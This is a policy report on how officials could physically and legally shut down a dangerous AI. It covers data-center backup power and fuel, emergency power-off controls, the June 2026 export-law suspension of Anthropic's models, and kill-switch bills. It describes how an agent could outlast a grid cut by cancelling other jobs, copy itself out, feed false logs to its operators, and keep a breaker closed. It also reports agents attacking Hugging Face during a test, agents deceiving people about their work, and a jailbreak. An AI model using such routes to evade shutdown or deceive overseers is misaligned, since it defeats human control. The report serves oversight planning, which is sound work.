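The grid connection is an attractive last resort because a utility can cut it without the AI company's passwords, logs or cooperation. Even an agent that can rewrite the company's permission checks can't reach a breaker that a utility crew opens by hand at a substation. But cutting the connection would start the data center's backup batteries and generators, just as a power outage from a storm would.

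### From the cut to the last of the fuel

*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes how data centers' backup power equipment works. The main component is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over as soon as grid power falters. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) with banks of batteries, while others put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the server racks. Another design keeps a flywheel spinning, and its momentum powers the site while a diesel engine starts.

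After a utility opened its breaker, events at a typical site would run roughly like this:

- Within milliseconds, the batteries or flywheels take over the computers. Some cooling equipment may stop.
- Within about 10 to 30 seconds, the diesel generators start and reach full speed.
- Within a minute or two, switches connect the generators to the site, the cooling restarts and the batteries begin to recharge.
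- After several minutes, the batteries would run out if the generators had failed to start.
- After hours or days, the fuel runs out unless someone delivers more.

A data center is most vulnerable in the first few minutes after its power is cut. If the generators don't start, it loses power when the batteries run out. If the cooling doesn't restart, densely packed chips may overheat and shut down sooner than that. Once the generators are running, how long the site can operate depends on how much fuel it has.

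A liter of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40 percent of that into electricity. It therefore burns about 0.25 liters for each kilowatt-hour it produces. For a site that draws 100 MW, including its cooling,

100,000 kW × 0.25 liters per kWh = 25,000 liters an hour,

or about 6,600 US gallons. Running for 48 hours takes 1.2 million liters. A large American tanker truck carries about 34,000 liters, so the operator would need some 35 truckloads to fill the tanks and about 18 a day to keep them full.

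Refuelling changes the result gradually. If F is the fuel in the tanks, u the hourly use and d the hourly deliveries, the site can run for

F ÷ (u − d) hours.

Without fuel deliveries, the site could run on its backup generators for 48 hours after its electricity was cut. Nine truckloads a day would replace about half the fuel it burns, extending that to about four days. With 18 truckloads a day, it could run until equipment failed.

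The operator can also make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of the computers. The table shows how long the same 1.2 million liters would last.

| Power the site still draws | Time without refuelling | Tankers needed to run indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2 days | 18 a day |
| 50 MW | 4 days | 9 a day |
| 10 MW | 20 days | 2 a day |
| 1 MW | 200 days | 1 every 6 days |

One megawatt is enough for several dozen servers with eight GPUs each, and one such server can hold a copy of a very large model. An agent that controlled the cluster-management software could cancel everyone else's jobs and keep its own running for months. But the lower rows are optimistic, because generators waste fuel at low load, the fuel may sit in separate tanks, and diesel engines need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours. Police at the gate could easily stop 18 tankers a day, but they might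 overlook one a week among ordinary deliveries.

Two days of backup power would give an AI more than enough time to copy itself elsewhere. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, it could send out a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. Whoever cuts the power should therefore cut the network first.

### What an emergency power-off button reaches

The utility can't cut off a data center's backup power, but the emergency power-off button in many computer rooms can, because it disconnects the equipment downstream of the batteries and generators. The US National Electrical Code requires such a control, though not necessarily a single button, in rooms wired under its special rules for computer equipment. The control must cut power to the room's electronics and dedicated cooling and disconnect any UPS batteries in the room from their load. An owner who follows the ordinary wiring rules instead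 can leave the control out.

The button usually covers one room or one zone. The generators outside keep running and supply the rest of the building. Small batteries inside the racks keep their servers on unless an electrician has wired the batteries into the button's circuit.

Because accidentally pressing the emergency power-off button can stop a whole hall, operators put it under a hinged cover, fit an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover, or require two actions to trigger it. These precautions delay a deliberate shutdown by a few seconds at most. Without the button, staff would have to open the breakers panel by panel.

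### "At best a weak backstop"

Colgan and colleagues conclude that cutting power from the grid is "at best a weak backstop". They consider a moderately dangerous system whose hardware officials can identify but whose software no developer can shut down. Their example is the hacking agent in a colocation center. They chose a moderate danger because officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Their conclusion is therefore strongest for a serious but limited incident, in which a utility would still want to know it was acting lawfully.

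They identify five failure modes that could undermine an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the agent is difficult because a utility knows each customer's address and consumption but not which model runs on the customer's servers. Officials would need records from the developer, the cloud provider or the building operator to trace the agent to an electricity meter.

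The legal obstacles may take longer to overcome than the generators. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), American grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people elsewhere. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but it could come too late. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

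### Virginia's unplanned tests

Colgan and colleagues argue that backup power keeps a data center running when it is disconnected from the grid. They cite two recent events in which data centers lost grid power and kept running. Grid operators have recorded three large events of this kind in Virginia since 2024. Their reports broadly support the claim about backup power, but they also show that the data centers disconnected themselves.

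On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. About 1,500 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid, from 60 Virginia sites according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power, and NERC found that utility equipment had disconnected none of the demand. Some of these controls count voltage disturbances and switch a site to backup after, typically, three in one minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand, which helps explain why about 1,260 MW didn't return for hours.

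A similar event followed on February 17, 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, puts the lost demand at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. A cable pulled loose from its fitting on a line owned by Dominion, the local utility, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Protective equipment isolated the line correctly, but nearby data centers switched to backup power anyway. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to switch about a minute later. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total load transferred at about 3,800 MW, PJM's largest ever. Customers moved back to the grid within 30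 minutes.

In effect, dozens of data centers lost outside power at the same moment without warning, and their backup systems took over as designed. The grid was still live, but that matters little for the computers, since the data centers' own equipment had stopped drawing from it. The reports cover demand on the grid, not individual servers, so servers in some halls may have crashed unnoticed. The sites also ran on generators for only half an hour or a few hours, which doesn't show that a site could last two days, especially if nobody would deliver fuel or send a mechanic.

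The events also show that cutting off many sites at once disturbs the grid. When demand vanishes, power plants briefly produce too much electricity, and frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, against a normal 60, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance within limits. A utility that had to disconnect several gigawatts of data centers would do better to stagger the cuts and warn the grid operator. Its crews would also have to watch for power coming from the site. Dominion's engineers, who presented their preliminary findings alongside Wharton, reported that one data center had fed electricity back into the damaged line.

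Regulators see these events as a threat to the grid and want data centers to stay connected through brief faults. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the sites "should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault the system had cleared normally. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for such customers by the end of 2026, and PJM expects rules on staying connected during voltage dips in 2027.

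The registration requirement in NERC's draft rules could help with an emergency shutdown. Owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 MW from high-voltage lines would have to register, which would give officials a list of large sites and the companies responsible for them. The list wouldn't show which models ran there, and an agent could use a smaller site that didn't have to register.

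American officials have even encouraged data centers to use their generators during ordinary power shortages. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to switch to backup power so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The department wanted the sites off the grid but had no need for them to stop computing.

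### Sites with their own power plants

Diesel generators are for emergencies, but a site with behind-the-meter generation makes its own electricity every day, so losing the grid may hardly affect it. xAI's data centers around Memphis are a prominent example. According to Bode in Techdirt, civil rights and environmental groups have sued over the 57 gas turbines that power them, arguing that the company lacked the necessary permits.

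A utility can cut only the power it supplies, which is none if the site generates all of its own. If a 100 MW site generates 60 MW itself, losing the grid leaves it with that 60 MW, plus whatever its batteries and diesel generators supply. The operator, or an AI that controlled the scheduler, could then drop the least important jobs and keep the rest running.

Gas turbines give outsiders another way to stop the site. Diesel is stored in tanks on site, but gas normally arrives through a pipeline, and few sites store much of it. The gas company can close a valve without entering the property, and the turbines will stop soon afterward. A gas-powered site without backup diesel may therefore be easier to cut off than one with two days of diesel. A data center powered by a nuclear plant beside it would be much harder to cut off, because a reactor can run for a year and a half or longer between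 refuellings. Officials would have to order the plant's operators to shut it down.

AI computing also puts unusual strain on a small, isolated power system. Malik reports that demand can briefly rise to 50 percent above a site's design capacity, and that half of a gigawatt site's demand can switch on and off every few seconds. The cranks have broken off some small gas engines at data centers. Ben Hertz-Shargel of the research firm Wood Mackenzie sees "tremendous technical risk" in running such a setup, whether or not it is fully disconnected from the grid, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *AI Demand Swings Could Jeopardize Both Co-located Energy Facilities and the Grid*.

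A data center in the middle of a large training run might fail soon after losing the grid, because its own generators would have to absorb every swing in power demand. But training causes the worst swings, and an AI that only needed to keep running could stop training and use a small, steady amount of power. Equipment failure usefully limits what a data center can do when cut off from the grid, but nobody can count on it to stop a particular AI within hours.

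### What Texas can order

Texas already has a law for reducing large customers' power use in an emergency. Governor Greg Abbott signed *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6) in June 2025. It concerns customers of the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. It is aimed at data centers and other large, non-critical users, and its main threshold is a demand of 75 MW.

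SB 6 gives ERCOT several ways to lower demand:

- Before a severe shortage, customers of at least 75 MW can join a voluntary program and reduce their use, or switch to backup power, when asked. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* notes that they must get at least 24 hours' notice.
- In a grid emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have utilities require certain large customers either to start their backup generators or to reduce their demand.
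- If the shortage is so bad that utilities must cut off customers to protect the grid, large non-critical users have to accept curtailment, as Utility Dive explains.

The law falls far short of an AI shutdown power, because a data center can obey the emergency order by starting its generators and keeping its computers running. The order applies to backup power that can meet at least half of a site's demand and can't be sent to the grid, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy guide. Even a site that must curtail could presumably keep running its own generators, since the purpose is to relieve the grid. SB 6 doesn't allow sites to exceed emissions limits, which might prevent some from running their generators for long.

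Another problem is that ERCOT can use these provisions only during an electricity shortage, which may not coincide with an attack by a rogue AI. Suppose an agent is attacking hospitals from a 200 MW data center near Dallas on a mild April day, when Texas has plenty of electricity. ERCOT couldn't use the provisions. During a winter storm, it could order the site to reduce its demand, but the agent might keep running on diesel power.

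SB 6 is more useful for the equipment, procedures and disclosures it requires. Before a new large customer connects to the high-voltage network, its utility must generally have the equipment and procedures to curtail it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, customers must also disclose whether they have backup generators that can meet at least half of their power needs. An official who wanted to shut down a Texas site would therefore know that it could be disconnected remotely and how much backup power to expect. Lawmakers could build on this by adding a different trigger and requiring the site to stop its generators.

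Other regions may offer a closer model. Hertz-Shargel says some approaches under discussion in PJM's market and in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, imply that data centers would have to shut down during a shortage without even using backup or on-site power. He thinks such terms could be a "deal breaker" for developers, according to Microgrid Knowledge. The industry's likely resistance to shutting down for a few hours suggests that it would strongly oppose a broader shutdown power.

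### When cutting the power would still work

Backup power delays a shutdown, but people can remove it too. The case for keeping electricity as a backstop is that at a known site, officials can control the fuel as well as the grid connection, and neither depends on the AI company's software. A complete physical shutdown might go as follows:

1. Carriers cut the site's network connections so that the AI can't copy itself out or call for help.
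2. The utility opens every line into the site and locks the switches. Large sites often have more than one connection.
3. The gas company closes its valve, and police turn back fuel trucks.
4. Staff or firefighters stop the generators with their manual controls and disconnect the batteries, using the emergency power-off button where there is one.
5. Someone with a handheld meter checks that no current reaches the racks.

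People who can get inside and know where the controls are can do the fourth step in minutes, whether the tanks hold fuel for two hours or two weeks. But they could also open the breakers to the racks, and might not need the utility at all. Cutting the grid adds most when they can't get in, for example because the operator refuses. In that case, though, someone inside may keep the generators running, and the utility and police would have to wait for the fuel to run out. This supports Colgan and colleagues' low opinion of grid disconnection when officials use it alone.

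Cutting the grid connection helps more when the staff are willing to shut the data center down but their controls have failed. Suppose an intruding AI has locked the operators out of the cluster software and the building management system, and the breaker panels are spread over several halls. Cutting the connection removes the main supply from every hall at once. The staff can then go to the generators, which are usually grouped together and have stop buttons on the machines themselves. The utility can also keep the power off afterward, so the AI can't bring the site back by closing breakers remotely.

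Some AI sites may have little backup power to remove. A training run can resume from a checkpoint, so an operator has less reason to buy generators for it than for a service that customers use all day. Cutting grid power to such a site would stop most of its computers once the batteries ran out. Officials would need to know in advance which sites lack much backup, which is another reason to collect records of backup equipment.

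The utility's controls are also computerized. Operators normally open breakers from a control room, using software that also shows whether the breaker has moved. AI is becoming part of this work. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites a review that found dozens of examples of AI improving on existing practices in energy systems. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York auditors saw a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

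Disabling the grid on a large scale looks very difficult. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. However, an AI trying to keep one data center powered would need to do much less. It might only have to block a command to a single substation, or make the operator's screen show a breaker as open when it was still closed. A utility can guard against this by sending a crew to open the substation's switches by hand and padlock them, provided the crew has a printed diagram of every line that feeds the data center.

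## Who may order a shutdown

A utility crew will padlock a substation only if someone with authority tells it to. No federal law was written for shutting down a dangerous AI, so when the US government wanted two models taken offline in June 2026, it used an export law.

On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved cybersecurity organizations. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to suspend access for all foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

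Outlook Business reports that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis, says the models were gone within hours and calls the practical effect "a global kill switch". The shutdown was fast because the order named two products, and Anthropic ran them and was willing to obey. The company also had a strong reason to comply before disputing the order, because willfully violating export controls is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

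### An export law used as an off switch

The order came from the Commerce Department, and Bloomberg published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for an export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. This one cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from all countries. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

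These laws probably don't cover the use of a chatbot. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the controls didn't already cover it.

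The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copycat model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible on its face, while the essay calls it novel and uncertain. Doubts about an order's legality don't delay a shutdown if the recipient obeys at once. When a company called Legion Legaltech challenged this order in court on June 23, the models had already been offline for 11 days.

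### What stayed on, and how the order ended

The order took the models away from customers but didn't require Anthropic to turn off any chips or delete any weights. It allowed American employees to keep using both models, and Anthropic didn't say in its statements whether they did. They probably ran Fable 5 at least for testing, because the company spent the next two weeks checking a repair to its safeguards. Foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 earlier than most customers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the department's letter of June 26, which dropped the licence requirement for these employees and for a list of trusted organizations.

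An earlier version, Mythos Preview, also stayed available to some of the roughly 200 organizations Anthropic had chosen to test it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Outlook Business reports that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access, but that Anthropic told the European Union's cybersecurity agency it could no longer join, despite having invited it earlier.

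The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic says the technique revealed only minor flaws that weaker models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including much less capable ones, could write the same exploit.

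The government lifted the order in two stages. On June 26 it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but its letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It removed the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for joint research. According to DW, the conditions for lifting the controls included a commitment to detect and address security risks.

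Cutting off customers makes sense when the danger is people misusing a model. It would have done little the following month about OpenAI's agents, which were running inside the company's own research systems. An order like June's could even slow the response to such an incident. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff from a model's weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

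### Who can stop a model today

A developer can stop a model on its own machines without anyone's permission. A cloud provider can usually suspend a customer under its contract, even if the customer objects, but it has to know that something is wrong. The operator of a colocation building can cut a tenant's power for a fire or an electrical fault. Because it has a contract with the tenant, it would take a legal risk by cutting the power on the word of an unknown caller who said the tenant's software had gone rogue.

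These parties may be unwilling to act against one another. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power, and offers Fable 5 to its own cloud customers. Amazon could presumably have stopped offering the model, but that would not have affected people who used it through Anthropic, and Amazon told the government instead.

Courts can overrule a company that refuses to act. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. In 2010 Microsoft used this procedure against Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, and the court had 277 of its domain names disabled before its operators could respond. But someone has to bring the case, give the judge a legal ground, and specify who should switch off what. That last step may take the longest if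 an AI agent is running on leased racks.

Nobody automatically takes over when the person in charge can't be reached. If a developer's executives don't answer the phone, their authority passes to the staff on duty only if the company arranged this beforehand. A regulator that can't reach the company may have no power to order the building operator to act instead. Export controls wouldn't help if an agent on an American server attacked an American hospital, because the attack need not involve a foreigner.

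### The proposals compared

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would cover any AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Companies would have to be able to stop such a system, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order them to do so after a "covered incident". A company that received an order would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied.

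In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On September 18, 2026, he signed an executive order asking for advice on a similar requirement. The order doesn't itself make companies install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains. The resulting recommendations, which he published on November 18, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that this power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

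The European Union already has a related power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. The table compares this law with the two American proposals.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations | EU AI Act |
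|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident", such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million of damage | An emergency in which the company won't contain its system | The Commission considers it necessary, for instance because of a serious systemic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | European Commission |
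| Ability required | Stop the system, cut off users, suspend accounts | Verified protocols for shutting models down | No specific shutdown mechanism |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order | For the legislature to set | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Testing | Government audit after an order | Developers demonstrate that they can shut models down | The Commission can evaluate models, but the law requires no shutdown drill |
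| Status | Introduced July 2026 | Published November 2026, not yet law | In force |

A simpler plan, the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a request that a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and that Kennedy rejected this as another delay. The bill would help only if a company wanted to stop a model and otherwise couldn't.

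A proposed British amendment on data-center shutdown would make exercises compulsory. The American bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, doesn't require them, so a company could claim for years that it can shut down its model, and the government would not check until an emergency. California's plan is stricter than the American bill, because the September order asked experts to consider independent verification of the switch "on an ongoing basis", in the words of Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

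None of the American proposals was close to becoming law as winter approached. Lieu told CNBC that he wanted Congress to pass his bill in 2026 (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-November Newsom was still complaining that Washington had left AI regulation to the companies. California legislators could introduce bills from December 7, but Newsom was about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign one.

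### Would the Lieu–Moran bill have covered the 2026 cases?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. It argues that the bill addresses both that problem and the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's text doesn't fit either case neatly.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of a covered incident. Officials could argue that breaking into another company was no longer part of the test, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were in a test throughout. OpenAI could also dispute whether it was a covered company, because the bill defines one partly by the technology it offers to others, and most of the agents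 ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A court might well side with the government on both points, but the agents would keep working during the dispute. The exclusion makes sense when a laboratory provokes a model into resisting shutdown inside a sealed environment, but much less sense once the model has got out.

The June case might not have justified an order under the bill, because the Secretary can issue one only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". A serious risk wouldn't be enough. Amazon's researchers had shown that Fable 5 could help a person find vulnerabilities, but nobody had died, the published accounts mention no major damage, and the model hadn't resisted its developer. Officials might try to argue that a model answering forbidden questions is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, which the bill counts as a loss of control.

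That phrase could cover a great deal. Ordinary software bugs often make an AI pursue the wrong goal, and METR found that agents at leading companies routinely deceived people about their work. Concealing an action from a monitor also counts as an incident, even if it does no harm. A broad definition lets officials act before anyone dies, but it also gives them a pretext for acting whenever they like. The bill guards against this mainly by requiring that any order be proportionate. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects to this kind of vagueness in the kill-switch debate, warning that it "remain[s] dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what they would shut off and when they would be justified.

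A $20 million daily fine would quickly ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, would lose less by paying the fine than by giving up all the model's revenue. The fine also requires notice and the chance of a hearing, so it might come long after the emergency. The provision that lets the Attorney General go to court would be more useful against a large company that refused to comply.

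### Misuse, false alarms and low standards

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials probably couldn't use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and would be more likely to use it wrongly. He calls a government kill switch over any information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and sees it as a threat to free speech. The article also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which lawmakers abandoned partly because of similar fears.

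The June suspension lends some support to the worry about abuse. The administration was already in a public fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks maintains that the jailbreak was serious and that the administration used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Outsiders had trouble telling who was right. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that the government had offered the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

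Lieu argues that officials already have the power in practice and should have "clear authority and process" for using it. His bill would require the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and then report to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would be refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department gave its final answer. That is a long wait for a hospital that depends on the model, but in June the company had no set procedure to follow.

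Anthropic takes a position between the two sides. It objected to the June order and warned that withdrawing models over such narrow flaws would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its support makes the idea harder to dismiss as hostile to the industry, although a large company may cope with regulation more easily than a small one.

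Critics who don't suspect officials of bad motives still worry about false alarms. The R Street Institute points out that all software has vulnerabilities that need repair, and asks whether the government will use a kill switch every time someone claims to have found one. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, sees the main problem as the lack of any option between inaction and shutdown. The outcome of the June dispute supports him. The government accepted a filter aimed at one technique, and if officials had asked for a narrower restriction while Anthropic built it, customers could have kept most of the model's abilities. The Lieu–Moran bill lists such measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one ability, and moving essential services to an earlier version.

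Thierer also fears that companies would do only what the law requires "as opposed to competing on safety", which would leave a "false baseline of safety". This seems most likely if the law requires only a written statement that a switch exists. The danger is smaller if it requires a result, such as stopping every copy within a set time in a surprise drill, because a company can't meet that standard with paperwork. But some companies may not have a good switch now, and Lieu's office notes that nothing currently requires them to have one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that good shutdown controls would help companies sell AI for riskier uses, which may be true if customers can tell good controls from bad ones.

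CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure, much as Nvidia's security chief argued about switches inside chips. The comparison is loose, because each company would build and operate its own switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill wouldn't give Homeland Security direct access to a company's servers or create a single government-controlled switch. An intruder could still misuse a company's switch to cut off its customers, or forge a shutdown order that the company then carries out, so companies would need a reliable way to verify orders.

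Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The Lieu–Moran bill's cost and revenue thresholds would mostly spare small developers, but a hospital whose software relied on a large company's model would still lose that software in a shutdown. Thierer's remaining objection, that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, is harder to answer because no domestic bill can change that.

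### From the order to the machine

The Lieu–Moran bill supports Colgan and colleagues' complaint that lawmakers settle who may order a shutdown but neglect how anyone would carry it out. In their example of a hacking agent in a colocation center, the firm that deployed the agent probably earns far less than $500 million a year from the model, so the Secretary couldn't send it an emergency order. The company that trained the model might qualify, but it doesn't control the racks. The building operator could cut the power, but the bill neither requires it to do so nor protects it if its tenant sues.

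The Secretary could fix part of this by rule, since the bill lets the department revise its definitions of covered companies and technology every year. But even if the rule covered smaller deployers, the order would still go to the firm whose controls have failed. Because the agent in the example feeds the firm false logs, the firm could honestly confirm that it had obeyed while the agent kept running. The bill's audit might uncover this, but only after the confirmation, and auditors who relied on the firm's records would see the same false logs.

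Even a cooperative developer may need other companies' help to shut down a model. When the June order ended, Anthropic could restore Fable 5 on its own services within a day, but it promised only to re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". Shutting a model down across several companies needs similar coordination in much less time.

A more complete law would specify a second recipient for every order, such as the cloud provider or the building operator, and when officials may turn to that recipient without waiting for the first. It would protect the second recipient from lawsuits for acting in good faith on a genuine order. It would also require companies to keep their contact details current and to have someone on duty who could act on an order. Officials would test this by calling at unusual hours, such as 5 a.m. on a Sunday.

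## How quickly human control could erode

A company that can stop its AI during a drill at 5 a.m. on a Sunday might fail the same drill a year later. Changes in its software, staff or habits could cause this without anyone deciding to give up control. How fast control could erode depends on which part of it is involved. People need to see what is running, decide to stop it, send a stop command that works, reach the machines in person if it doesn't, and manage without the AI afterward. A company can lose any of these abilities and keep the others. The timescales below are rough judgments.

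| Ability | What could erode it | How fast | How people could regain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what is running | More agents than people can follow, or an intruder in the monitoring accounts | Months, or hours with an intruder | Register every job, and measure power and traffic on separate equipment |
| Decide to stop it | A rising cost of stopping, unclear authority | Months to years | Agree on triggers beforehand and give staff on duty standing authority |
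| Send an order that machines obey | Agents with rights over logins, schedulers or monitors | An afternoon | Revoke the rights the same day, then spend days or weeks looking for hidden accounts |
| Reach the machines | Fewer trained staff on site, electronic locks, copies elsewhere | Years for a building, minutes for a copy | Train staff and fit manual switches within months, though some copies may stay lost |
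| Manage without the AI | People stop practicing and learning the work | Years | Years of training, or less if some staff stay in practice |

### Early signs at Anthropic

Many of the available figures come from Anthropic, which began publishing them in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analyzed from that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system later flags about 100,000 of the agents' records a week for more automated review, which passes about 50 on to people.

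Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two records per thousand are flagged. If both figures cover the same traffic, the agents produce 50 million to 100 million records a week, and people read about one in every one or two million. That may be enough while the filters work, but people who read so few records would have trouble noticing if the filters failed.

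A company can also regain the ability to see what is running. OpenAI had no monitors on the hacking test that led to the July attack. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it now monitors every internal deployment in which its frontier models use tools. But wider coverage may not be enough. OpenAI has also warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

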